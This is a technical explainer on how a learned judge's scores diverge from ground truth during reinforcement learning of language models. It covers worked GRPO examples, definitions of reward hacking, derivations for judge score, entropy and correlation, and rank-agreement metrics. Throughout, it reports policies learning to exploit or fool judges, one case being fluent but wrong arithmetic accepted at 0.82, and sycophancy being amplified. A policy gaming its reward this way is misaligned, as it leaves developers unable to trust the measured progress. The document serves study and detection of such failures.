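# Detecting when a learned judge has come apart from the truth: rank correlation, policy entropy and judge-assigned score

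## What it means for a judge and the truth to come apart

Reinforcement learning improves a language model by scoring its answers and adjusting the model to write more like the ones that scored well. If there is an answer key or a set of software tests, a short program can do the scoring. Otherwise, developers often use a second model, called a learned judge. Some judges are reward models, which developers train to predict human ratings, and others are ordinary language models prompted to give a verdict. In both cases, the score is an estimate of the answer's actual correctness or quality, which is called the ground truth.

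The policy is the model being trained. For each prompt, it defines a probability distribution over possible answers. As long as the judge's scores track ground truth on the answers the policy writes, a rising score means the policy is improving. But training changes those answers, and sometimes the judge too. The judge has diverged from the truth when its scores no longer track ground truth on the answers the policy now writes.

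*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives an example. The task is to find how many pictures three people drew in total if Randy drew 5, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy worked out in clean, orderly sentences that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, but then added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The judge, a 7-billion-parameter model, gave this solution 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, high enough to count as accepted.

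### The training loop

At each step of Wang's training runs, the policy randomly samples eight answers to each of eight problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The judge is given each problem and answer, without the reference solution, and is asked whether the final answer is correct. The more strongly it favors "Yes" over "No", the higher the score, which is used as the reward.

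The update follows a method called GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, which compares each answer with the others for the same problem. An answer with reward r gets the advantage

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Suppose four of the eight answers about Randy's pictures scored 0.82 and the other four 0.40. The mean is 0.61 and the standard deviation 0.21, so the first four get an advantage of +1 and the rest −1. The update makes the first four more probable and the rest less so, and the next step samples from the updated policy. Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) point out in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* that a group whose answers all score the same carries no learning signal. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer, 41, so if the fluent solution ending in 31 scored 0.82, training reinforces it exactly as it would a correct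 one.

Yue and Vance (2026) stress in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* that a reward can only reinforce answers the policy already gives. The wrong sum must appear in some sample before the loop can amplify it.

Developers use the KL divergence to measure how far training has moved the policy from its starting point. They sample answers from the current policy, take the logarithm of each answer's probability now, subtract the logarithm of its probability under the starting policy, and average the results. Zero means that nothing has changed. Five nats (units of natural logarithm) means that a typical answer is now about 150 times as probable as it was at the start. Many training recipes, including those of Yue and Vance but not Wang, subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to keep the policy close to its starting point. The KL divergence measures only distance,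 so a large value can also come from a policy that has learned something useful, such as how to add.

Researchers accept learned judges that can mark wrong answers as correct mostly because they have nothing better for many tasks. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post from a Google DeepMind team, Brown-Cohen and Kenton list writing quality, matters of taste and open-ended research as tasks that no program can grade. Tests can show that code runs, but they can hardly show that another programmer could maintain it. Human grading is impractical when a single attempt at a task runs to millions of tokens. Experiments on divergence nonetheless tend to use mathematics, because researchers can keep an answer key out of training and use it to check whether answers are correct. The best-measured cases therefore come from a domain where a learned judge isn't strictly needed.

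### Whether the policy moves or the judge does

A frozen judge doesn't change while the policy trains, so it would have given the solution ending in 31 the same score of 0.82 if Wang had shown it that solution before the first step. Training changes how often the policy writes wrong solutions like this one, which the judge scores too highly. In the runs with this policy and this judge, the judge accepted about 22% of the policy's wrong answers at the start and 54% between steps 101 and 150.

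*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) offers an explanation for why judges have such errors to begin with. A judge that sees a candidate answer without a reference can assess only how plausible the answer looks, and some wrong answers look very plausible. The answer to the picture problem fits this explanation, because it uses the right method, is tidily laid out and is correct at every step except the last. A judge can also have the opposite fault and reject correct answers. Yue and Vance trained a model to answer or say "I don't know", using a strict judge that had rejected eleven of the model's twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states. After training, the model declined to answer 98% of the questions about such capitals that it had known the answers to.

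A co-trained judge is updated along with the policy, often because one model does both jobs. As a result, the same solution might score 0.40 one week and 0.90 the next. Sarr (2026), in *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play*, studied this in a setting small enough to measure exactly. Every answer is a string of four tokens from a vocabulary of eight, which makes 4,096 possible answers, each with a known true quality. The judge's scores partially agreed with true quality at the start. By the end of co-training, the correlation between them averaged 0.45, compared with 0.72 for a judge frozen after its initial training.

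Co-training does not always have this effect. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) had a model judge its own moral arguments and tested the judge on human-rated pairs of arguments before and after training. Where both versions reached a clear verdict, they agreed with people about equally often (82.4% before, 82.2% after), but the share of pairs left undecided grew from 33.5% to 47.3%. In *J-Zero* (2026), a system that trains a judge together with the model it scores, the judge's accuracy on a standard test rose slightly, from 92.6% to 93.9%. Both results come from fixed sets of answers, though, and a judge can stay accurate on those while becoming less accurate on the kinds of answers the policy has recently learned to write.

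Researchers can separate the two effects by rescoring answers. The answers have changed if a saved copy of the original judge also wrongly accepts the new ones, and the judge has changed if its current version gives old answers different scores. Zhou ran the first test on a model that both wrote and judged the answers. The original judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after it, so the policy's answers had become more convincing, whether or not the judge had also changed.

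In Sarr's world, freezing the judge removed the drift but barely improved true quality, which ended at 1.61 with the frozen judge and 1.59 with the co-trained one.

It is still an open question whether this divergence is inevitable. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws. In their experiments, every policy trained directly on a judge's rewards learned to fool it. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a counterexample in which the average reward never rose above the policy's true accuracy over 25,600 samples per run. However, that policy was small, at 1.7 billion parameters, and longer training or stronger optimisation might have produced a different result.

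### Gains first, or no gains at all

Even with a frozen judge, true quality can change in different ways during training. In overoptimisation, it first rises and then falls while the judge's score keeps climbing. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the blog post, reports a clear example on competition-style mathematics with a judge weaker than the policy. Accuracy on held-out problems began slightly below 67%, peaked near 73% and then declined, while the reward kept rising. A plausible explanation is that solving more problems was at first the easiest way to raise the judge's score, and that fooling the judge became more effective once those gains ran short.

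The first phase is missing from Wang's runs. Across 12 pairings of policy and judge, none gained more than 4 percentage points of held-out accuracy at any point in training, averaged over repeated runs. The judge's acceptance rate rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. For example, a 3-billion-parameter judge went from accepting 57% of a half-billion-parameter policy's answers to accepting 91%, while the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Wang interprets this as the policy exploiting errors that the judge made from step 0. But a frozen judge's errors are present from step 0 in Kenton's runs too. The two sets of runs differ in whether the policy learns anything useful before it starts exploiting those errors.

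Wang repeated the training with the answer key as the reward. The larger policy gained 5.4 points, so the judge does seem responsible for that policy's missing progress. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, with a margin of error that includes zero, so it may simply have had little to learn from so short a run. The result also depends on how accuracy is measured. The figures above are for greedy answers, which the policy writes by taking the most probable token each time. Accuracy on the random samples drawn during training rose and then fell in 11 of the 12 pairings, which looks like overoptimisation. When Wang checked four of them at step 50, the early rise came mostly from the policy concentrating its samples on the answers it would have given greedily anyway.

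Overoptimisation still produces a good version of the policy at some point during training, whereas Wang's pattern has no peak worth looking for. Kenton and colleagues note, however, that nobody can locate the peak in overoptimisation without truth labels.

### Two definitions of reward hacking

The usual name for raising a reward by exploiting its errors, instead of doing the task better, is reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J(π) for the average reward that a policy π earns. A proxy reward, here the judge, is hackable with respect to the true reward if there are two policies π and π′ such that

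J_judge(π) < J_judge(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Suppose a policy π always solves the picture problem tersely and correctly, and the judge scores its solution 0.60. Another policy, π′, always writes the fluent solution ending in the wrong answer, 31, which the judge scores 0.82. Moving from π to π′ raises the judge's score but lowers the true score, and one such pair of policies is enough to show that the judge and the truth have come apart.

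The condition is very easy to meet. Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies may spread their probability freely, a judge avoids it only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The proof is short if a policy may choose at random between two others. Suppose neither reward is constant and the two rewards never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. Take a policy that is best by both rewards and one that is worst by both, and consider all mixtures of the two. Any third policy earns the same judge score as some mixture and the same true reward as some mixture. If those mixtures differ, one halfway between them beats the third policy by one reward and loses to it by the other, which contradicts the assumption. The mixtures must therefore be the same, so the two rankings coincide.

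Practically every learned judge is therefore hackable before training begins. Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition is strict and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. Hackability is a weakness that a policy might exploit.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, tie the definition to a starting point. Their proxy must correlate positively with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy:

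J_true(π) < J_true(π_base).

This condition does not strictly require a loss of correlation, although the paper is known for that result. In five test environments, Laidlaw and colleagues found that the proxy correlated with the truth under the base policy, but that after unrestrained optimisation the correlation broke down and true reward dropped. In the language-model environment, where a larger reward model stood in for the truth, true reward fell from 16.4 to 9.2. The optimised policy had moved to behaviour that the base policy hardly ever showed, and the original correlation was not guaranteed to hold there.

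Both definitions assume a frozen judge. One can apply the condition of Skalse and colleagues to a co-trained judge at any single step, but neither definition covers a change in the score of an unchanged answer. The two definitions also classify the possible courses of a run differently. The table assumes that the judge's score rises throughout the run and that the starting policy is the base policy.

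| True quality during the run | The run contains a pair of the kind Skalse and colleagues define | Hacking according to Laidlaw and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rises, then falls back part of the way | Yes | No |
| Rises, then falls below its starting level | Yes | Yes |
| Falls without ever rising | Yes | Yes |
| Stays flat | No | No |

Going by greedy accuracy, the policy that wrote the solution ending in 31 belongs in the last row. Its accuracy was 61% both at the start and at step 150, while the judge's acceptance rose from 66% to 78%. Neither definition counts that run as hacked, even though the judge's score had become a poor measure of the policy's progress. Judge–policy divergence is broader and includes this run.

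### Three measurements

Rank correlation measures how closely two scores agree on the order of the same answers, from −1 for exact reversal to 1 for full agreement. The common versions are Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau. If the judge ranks the fluent but wrong 31 above a terse, correct 41, the correlation drops. Computing it requires truth labels, and to detect a policy moving toward answers that a frozen judge can't score reliably, those labels must be for answers sampled from the current policy. Sarr's frozen judge kept its correlation of 0.72 because it was measured on a fixed set of 4,096 strings, which a frozen judge always ranks the same way.

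Policy entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over tokens or whole answers. It is calculated only from the policy's own probabilities, so it doesn't measure whether the answers are correct. Eight identical solutions suggest an entropy near zero whether they end in 31 or 41.

Judge-perceived quality is the average score the judge gives the policy's current answers. Computing it requires only the judge and the policy's samples, both of which the training loop already has at every step. It is also the number that training pushes up. The solution ending in 31 adds 0.82 to the total.

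Sarr recorded rank correlation, policy entropy and judge-assigned score in the runs with a co-trained judge. The correlation fell, and the entropy was close to zero by the third round. The judge-assigned score rose until the end of the runs, although in most of them true quality barely changed after the first round.

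## What each measure responds to, derived and worked through

A model of training simple enough to solve on paper shows what moves each of the three curves that Sarr recorded. Take one prompt and a finite list of possible answers. A frozen judge gives answer y the score J(y), and the answer's true quality is q(y). (In the definitions of reward hacking above, J stood for a policy's average reward. From here on it is the score of a single answer.) If the starting policy writes y with probability p_0(y), the trained policy writes it with probability

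p_b(y) = p_0(y) exp(b J(y)) / Z(b),

where Z(b) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number b is the optimisation pressure, and at b = 0 the policy is still the starting one. When one answer scores 0.1 more than another, raising b by 10 multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring answer by about 2.7.

### Why training should follow this formula

The formula is the exact solution of training with a KL penalty. Suppose the aim is to maximise the average judge score minus 1/b times the KL divergence from the starting policy. For any policy p, this objective equals

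(log Z(b) − KL(p ‖ p_b)) / b,

where KL(p ‖ p_b) is the KL divergence of p from p_b. Since log Z(b) doesn't depend on p, the best policy is the one that brings the divergence to zero, which is p_b itself. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from this solution and note that common algorithms such as PPO approximate it when they run close to convergence on a flexible enough model.

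Natural policy gradient produces the same policies through successive updates, without any penalty. It measures the size of an update by how far the policy's probabilities move, rather than its parameters. The policy has to be a tabular softmax, meaning that each answer has its own adjustable number and the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of those numbers. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves that each update of such a policy multiplies an answer's probability by the exponential of the step size η times the answer's advantage, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. For a judge that scores whole answers, the advantage is J(y) minus the current average score, and the average cancels in the rescaling. After k updates, the policy is therefore p_b with b = kη.

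According to *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024), each of these updates also solves its own small KL-penalised problem, with the penalty measured from the previous policy. So we can read p_b either as the end of a run with a KL penalty, like those of Yue and Vance, or as a point partway through a run without one, like Wang's.

A language model trained with GRPO only approximates this. It has no separate parameter for every answer, so an update that favours one answer also shifts the probabilities of others, including answers to other prompts. It also learns from a few samples at a time, so it often misses rare answers. An answer with a probability of 1% appears in only about 8% of groups of eight. GRPO also divides the advantages by the group's standard deviation. In the idealised model, this would make b grow faster as the scores become more alike, but the policy for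 a given prompt would still pass through the same stages.

Researchers can also apply the formula to a language model's answers without training anything. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts and weighted each answer in proportion to exp(bJ). They treated a larger reward model's scores as the truth, so they could compute the true quality of each reweighted pool exactly. They describe the procedure as an idealised form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

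### Three derivatives

To see how the policy changes with b, take the logarithm of the formula:

log p_b(y) = log p_0(y) + b J(y) − log Z(b).

The derivative of log Z(b) with respect to b is the average score E[J], so

dp_b(y)/db = p_b(y) (J(y) − E[J]).

An answer gains probability exactly when the judge scores it above the policy's current average. Multiplying both sides by q(y) and adding up over all answers gives the change in average true quality:

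dE[q]/db = Cov(q, J).

The covariance on the right is the average of (q − E[q])(J − E[J]). It is positive if the answers that the judge scores above average also tend to be better than average. Here and below, every average, variance and covariance is on-policy, meaning it weights each answer by its current probability p_b. Shapira and colleagues prove the same identity for any bounded property of an answer. They focus on whether an answer endorses a user's false belief. Optimisation makes such endorsements more common as long as their covariance with the reward is positive.

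Putting J in the place of q gives the change in judge-perceived quality:

dE[J]/db = Var(J).

When the judge is frozen, the slope of judge-perceived quality depends on the variance of the judge's scores across the policy's answers. A variance cannot be negative, so judge-perceived quality cannot fall, whatever errors the judge makes. It stops rising only when the judge gives the same score to every answer the policy still writes. If the judge is trained alongside the policy, the slope has a second term, the average change in the scores of existing answers, which can be negative.

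The entropy is H = −Σ p_b(y) log p_b(y). Differentiating it produces a sum of dp_b/db times log p_b and a plain sum of dp_b/db. The plain sum is zero, because the probabilities always add up to 1. What remains is

dH/db = −Cov(log p_b, J).

*No Free Lunch* (2025) gives the same covariance as the approximate effect of a single natural-policy-gradient update. Substituting the expression for log p_b splits it into two parts:

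dH/db = −Cov(log p_0, J) − b Var(J).

If the starting policy is uniform, log p_0 is the same for every answer, so the first covariance is zero and the slope of the entropy is −b Var(J). The slope of the judge's average score is Var(J). With a uniform start, anyone who knows b can therefore calculate the whole entropy curve from the judge-score curve, and measuring entropy separately adds no information.

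True quality q appears only in the derivative of E[q]. The other two derivatives contain only the judge's scores and the policy's probabilities. With many prompts, average true quality changes by the average of the within-prompt covariances, so it doesn't matter whether the judge scores easy prompts higher than hard ones.

Entropy can also rise if the judge favours answers that were rare at the start. In the problem about the three people's pictures, suppose the starting policy writes a fluent solution ending in 31 with probability 0.9 and a terse solution ending in the correct 41 with probability 0.1. The judge gives the fluent solution 0 and the terse one 1. Entropy starts at 0.33 nats, rises to 0.69 at b = 2.2, where the two solutions are equally probable, and falls back to 0.33 at b = 4.4, where the policy writes the correct solution 90% of the time. If the common solution were correct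 and the rare one wrong, entropy would change in the same way while accuracy fell from 90% to 10%.

Researchers disagree about how well the entropy formula describes real training runs. In the experiments of *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, the covariance matched the measured changes in entropy exactly. But *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the rank correlation between the covariance and the change in entropy was generally small during GRPO training of a 7-billion-parameter model. The paper tentatively attributes this to the optimiser, because the theory assumes plain gradient steps, whereas developers usually train language models with AdamW, which adapts the size of the steps to past gradients. Given this conflict, the derivatives are a better guide to which way a measure tends to move,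 and why, than to its value at a particular training step.

### One wrong score in a hundred

Suppose there are 100 answers with true qualities 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1.00, and the starting policy writes each of them equally often. The judge scores 99 of them at exactly their true quality, but gives the worst answer 1.01, the highest score of all.

Measured over this fixed set of answers, the rank correlation between judge and truth is very high. When there are no ties, Spearman's rho for n answers is

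rho = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between an answer's rank by quality and its rank by judge score. The worst answer moves from last place to first, a difference of n − 1, and each of the other n − 1 answers slips by one place. So Σd² = (n − 1)² + (n − 1) = n(n − 1), and

rho = 1 − 6/(n + 1).

For n = 100 this is 0.94, and like the correlation for Sarr's frozen judge, it stays the same throughout training. The same mistake is even harder to see in a longer list. With 1,000 answers rho would be 0.994, but strong enough optimisation would still lead the policy to write only the worst answer.

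The table shows how the policy changes as the pressure increases. Its last column is the on-policy Pearson correlation, the covariance of q and J divided by the product of their standard deviations.

| b | Average judge score | Average true quality | Entropy (nats) | Probability of the worst answer | On-policy correlation of q and J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.515 | 0.505 | 4.61 | 1% | 0.94 |
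| 10 | 0.915 | 0.820 | 3.30 | 9.5% | 0.03 |
| 100 | 1.004 | 0.372 | 1.04 | 63% | −0.79 |

Up to b = 10, the policy mostly learns to avoid the many poor answers that the judge scores correctly, and true quality rises from 0.505 to 0.820. The worst answer also becomes more probable, but it starts at 1%, so it does little damage at first. Once most of the poor answers are gone, the policy has little way to raise the judge's score except by giving the worst answer more often, which now takes probability from nearly perfect answers.

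The turning point follows from the first derivative. The judge overrates the worst answer by exactly 1.00 and makes no other error, so average true quality is the average judge score minus the probability P of the worst answer. Its slope is therefore

Cov(q, J) = Var(J) − P (1.01 − E[J]).

This is zero at about b = 10.5, when the policy writes the worst answer 10% of the time. True quality rises until that point, while the on-policy covariance is positive, and falls once the covariance turns negative. Shapira and colleagues warn of this kind of reversal, in which a few rare answers with extremely high rewards can come to dominate as the pressure grows, even if they hardly matter at first.

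Reward hacking starts just past the peak under Skalse and colleagues' definition, but under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition it starts only at about b = 68, when true quality drops below its starting value of 0.505.

On-policy rank correlation gives a late warning too. Kendall's tau is the probability that judge and truth order two different answers drawn from the policy the same way, minus the probability that they order them oppositely. At b = 10 it is still 0.64, even though the covariance is almost zero. It turns negative only at about b = 35, by which time true quality has fallen to 0.69. Tau counts how many pairs the judge misorders, whereas true quality also depends on how bad each mistake is. Misordering two answers with true qualities of 0.99 and 1.00 affects tau as much as misordering two with 0.01 and 1.00. So although on-policy rank correlation depends on the truth, its sign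 need not match the direction in which true quality is moving.

None of the other columns marks the turning point. The judge's score keeps rising, but more slowly, because its slope, Var(J), shrinks from 0.083 at b = 0 to 0.0099 at b = 10 and 0.00009 at b = 100. A perfect judge's score would level off in the same way. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a similar decline in slope, proportional to 1/b², for a reward that depends on one continuous feature of the answer. The entropy falls smoothly, from the equivalent of an even choice among 100 answers to one among about 27 at b = 10 and about 3 at b = 100.

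### The same record with a different truth

The control keeps the judge's 100 scores and the starting policy but sets each answer's true quality to 0.01 less than its score. The answer scored 1.01 is now the best, with quality 1.00. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the policy, because the constant cancels in Z(b), so this judge leads to the same policy as a perfect one.

The judge's average score is again 0.515, 0.915 and 1.004 at the three values of b, and the entropy is 4.61, 3.30 and 1.04. Both curves are the same as before at every b because neither calculation uses the true qualities. But true quality in the control rises from 0.505 to 0.905 and then 0.994, and the correlation between judge and truth is exactly 1 throughout.

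The argument also applies to the KL divergence from the starting policy, the spread of the judge's scores within a group, the share of answers above some threshold and any combination of these, because all are calculated from J, p_0 and p_b, which are the same in both cases. So without a further assumption, no quantity computed from the judge and the policy alone can show that the judge has diverged from the truth. Knowing the average or spread of true quality at the start doesn't help, because both cases contain the same 100 qualities, attached to different answers. Someone who reads the answer scored 1.01 and can tell whether it is good could distinguish the two cases, but that person would be supplying a truth label.

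Several papers prove versions of this result. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), an agent sees a reward that may differ from the true one. Suppose the true rewards lie between 0 and 1. For every possible true reward R, there is a second world in which the true reward is 1 − R and the corruption differs so that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds, and any increase in true reward in one is matched by an equal decrease in the other. The paper concludes that if corruption can take any form, no policy's worst-case shortfall can be less than half that of the worst policy.

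*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, shows that knowing the judge is being fooled isn't enough to tell which answers are wrong. For any monitor that sees the training record and any answer the checker has accepted, there is a set of true labels under which the monitor mislabels that answer with probability at least one half. These labels are consistent with the record and include wrong answers that the checker accepts. The paper adds that training might still reduce the number of wrong answers the checker accepts without identifying each one.

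*STAR-GRPO* (2026) makes the same point about a list of rewards with no other information. Whatever their distribution, the rewards could all come from clean answers or all from answers that exploit the judge through their form. In the second case, each answer's score could fall by any amount if the judge saw it in a standard form.

These results show that no unlabelled measure is guaranteed to work whatever the truth may be. One could still be useful evidence in practice, depending on what developers can reasonably assume about the judge's errors.

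### Assumptions that would help

The simplest assumption is that the judge's score is never wrong by more than ε on any answer. Average true quality is then within ε of the average score, and if the average score rises by more than 2ε, average true quality must have improved. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* considers an assumption of this kind and rejects it as unrealistic, because in all of its motivating examples a state with little or no true reward yields a high observed reward. Learned judges also make large errors. If correct answers are worth 1 and wrong ones 0, a wrong answer that scores 0.82, like the one ending in 31, is an error of 0.82.

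Limiting the number of errors does not reliably protect the policy, since one wrong score among 100 was enough to ruin it in the example. The 2017 paper similarly proves that even if at most two states are corrupt, both a standard agent and one designed to pursue the true reward can end up with close to the worst possible result.

A more useful assumption combines labels from the start of training with a limit on how far the policy has moved. Write e = J − q for the judge's error, and suppose that labels on the starting policy's answers have established its mean and standard deviation there. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the mean error under the trained policy:

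mean of e under p_b ≤ mean of e under p_0 + D × (standard deviation of e under p_0),

where D² = Σ (p_b(y) − p_0(y))² / p_0(y) measures how far the policy has moved and doesn't depend on the truth. In the 100-answer example, the error has a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.0995 at the start. At b = 10, D is 2.00, so the mean error is at most 0.209 and true quality must be at least 0.915 − 0.209 = 0.706. That is well above the starting value of 0.505, which proves that the policy has improved, although nobody has labelled an answer from the trained policy. At b = 100, D is 6.72 and the guaranteed minimum is only 0.325, so the improvement is no longer certain.

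The difficulty is estimating the standard deviation. A random sample of 50 starting answers would miss the worst answer about 60% of the time, and the judge would then appear perfect. In a language model, misjudged answers may be far rarer than one in a hundred. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) raises the related objection that, under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, judge and truth may differ by any amount on answers that the base policy never writes.

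Restricting the policies that training can reach also weakens the impossibility results. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates, in corrected form, a theorem by Skalse and colleagues. Under a mild condition, any finite set of policies has an unhackable proxy that doesn't simply rank the policies as the truth does. The flawed judge in the example is harmless if training can only stop at b = 0, 5 or 10, because true quality at those points is 0.505, 0.773 and 0.820, in the same order as the judge's scores. But choosing 10 as the last safe stopping point required knowing the true qualities.

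Developers can also assume that a second judge, or the same judge shown the answer in another form, doesn't share the first judge's errors. Or they can assume that a new run resembles earlier runs in which they knew the truth. If entropy fell below some level in those runs whenever the judge stopped agreeing with the truth, a similar fall in a new run is a reason to check. Entropy is then a statistical predictor, and developers have to measure its reliability. A threshold learned with one policy and judge may not hold for another.

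## Rank correlation between the judge and the truth

Suppose careful readers rate five short stories written for the same prompt, and a learned judge scores them too.

| Story | Readers' rating | Judge's score | Readers' rank | Judge's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.80 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.85 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.60 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.40 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 0.1 | 0.75 | 5 | 3 |

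Spearman's rho is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation computed on the ranks instead of the scores. The squared differences between the ranks add up to 8, so the formula from the 100-answer example gives 1 − 6 × 8 / (5 × 24) = 0.60.

Kendall's tau compares the judge's order with the readers' order for each pair of stories. Of the ten pairs that five stories make, the judge puts seven in the same order as the readers and reverses three (A and B, C and E, D and E), so tau is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.40. Both measures use only the order, so story E would lower them by the same amount with a score of 0.61 as it does with 0.75.

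### Ties

Many judges score in coarse steps. If this one rounded its scores to the nearest 0.2, stories A, B and E would all get 0.8. In Spearman's rho, tied stories share the average of the places they occupy, so each of these would get rank 2. The shortcut formula doesn't hold when there are ties, but rho can still be calculated as the Pearson correlation of the ranks, which is 0.34 here. *Play Favorites* (2025) uses this tie-corrected version to compare judges with human annotators, because both rate on ordinal scales.

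For Kendall's tau the usual correction is tau-b:

tau-b = (pairs in the same order − pairs reversed) / √(pairs the truth separates × pairs the judge separates).

After rounding, the judge ranks five pairs correctly, reverses two and ties three, so tau-b is 3/√(10 × 7) = 0.36. Rounding removed the judge's mistake about A and B, but it also removed its correct ranking of both above E.

A judge's scores can be tied in most comparisons. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) used GPT-5 to score answers from 0 to 100. The scores took only about 20 different values, and 66.5% of the comparisons between answers to the same prompt were ties. When the scores differed, their ranking agreed with the reference labels 67.6% of the time. Counting each tie as a coin toss lowers the agreement rate to 55.2%.

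Part of the problem was scoring answers one at a time. When Landesberg had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs of answers side by side, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%. Among pairs that GPT-5 had previously tied but the labels separated, it now chose correctly 78.5% of the time. Training with GRPO on the single scores would have lost that information, because GRPO gives tied answers the same advantage.

### When the truth is only right or wrong

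For a mathematics problem with an answer key, true quality has just two values. Two correct answers have no true order, and neither do two wrong ones, so any difference in score within either group lowers the rank correlation. If a perfect judge gives 50 correct and 50 wrong answers 100 different scores, with every correct answer above every wrong one, its tie-corrected rho is only 0.87 and its tau-b is 0.71.

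Researchers therefore use other measures, most of which start from a table of verdicts, called a confusion matrix. Here is one for 100 answers:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (60) | 54 | 6 |
| Wrong answers (40) | 12 | 28 |

The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, 12/40 or 30%. The false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects, 6/60 or 10%. The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, combines all four cells:

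MCC = (54 × 28 − 12 × 6) / √(66 × 34 × 60 × 40) = 0.62.

The numbers under the root are the totals of accepted, rejected, correct and wrong answers. When the verdict and the truth each have only two values, the Pearson correlation, Spearman's rho and tau-b all equal the MCC, so it is the natural replacement for rank correlation here. Kenton and colleagues track the MCC in their debate training.

If the judge gives scores instead of verdicts, the MCC depends on the threshold for accepting an answer. The AUC (area under the curve) doesn't require a threshold. It is the probability that a random correct answer scores above a random wrong one, counting ties as half. A judge that scores at random gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs the judge puts in the right order minus the number it reverses, divided by the total number of pairs. If only pairs of one correct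 and one wrong answer are counted, this equals 2 × AUC − 1.

The plain rate of agreement is less informative than any of these. In *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026), two human graders agreed on 70% of one model's mathematics answers, yet Cohen's kappa, a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance, was 0.00. The paper attributes this to unbalanced classes. If 70% of the answers were correct, a judge that accepted every answer would also have 70% agreement with the answer key and a kappa of 0.00.

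False positives and false negatives also determine what training does with the scores. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses GRPO with a yes/no grader that makes each kind of error at a constant rate. The average advantage of correct answers exceeds that of wrong ones by

(1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate) / (standard deviation of the verdicts).

For the judge in the table, the numerator is 0.60 and the standard deviation is 0.47, which gives a gap of about 1.27. If the numerator drops below zero, training reinforces wrong answers.

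The numerator weights the two kinds of error equally, but they may not be equally harmful. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) injected errors into the reward of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. Rejecting 10% of correct answers lowered average accuracy on six benchmarks from 48.4% to 47.8%, while accepting 10% of wrong answers lowered it to 46.8%. These differences are small and come from three runs per setting, but they are a reason to report the false-positive rate separately. Another reason is that this rate directly measures how often the judge accepts wrong answers.

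### Pooled or within prompts

With many prompts, one can compute a pooled correlation across all answers or a within-prompt correlation that compares only answers to the same prompt. The two can differ a lot. If a judge gives 0.9 to every answer to an easy question and 0.5 to every answer to a hard one, its scores will correlate well with quality in the pooled data, even though they don't distinguish between better and worse answers to the same question.

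Landesberg measured the difference on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four candidate answers, three from versions of one 70-billion-parameter model and one from a larger model. The judge was GPT-5, and reference labels supplied with the data stood in for the truth. The pooled Pearson correlation was 0.47, and the within-prompt correlation was 0.27.

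Landesberg also calculated how much the judge's choices improved on random selection. If four answers have true qualities 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, perfect selection gets 0.90 and a random pick averages 0.74, so the possible gain is 0.16. A judge that ties all four answers recovers none of it. Over the 5,000 prompts, GPT-5 recovered 21.0% of the possible gain and picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

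The pooled figure is higher because most of the variation lies between prompts: 74% of the variance of the judge's scores and 81% of the variance of the labels. Splitting each score into its prompt's average and a deviation from it gives

pooled r = r between prompts × √(0.74 × 0.81) + r within prompts × √(0.26 × 0.19).

The within-prompt term is 0.27 × 0.22, or about 0.06, so the other 0.41 of the pooled 0.47 comes from agreement about which prompts have better answers. The judge would still have a pooled correlation of 0.41 if it couldn't rank answers to the same prompt at all.

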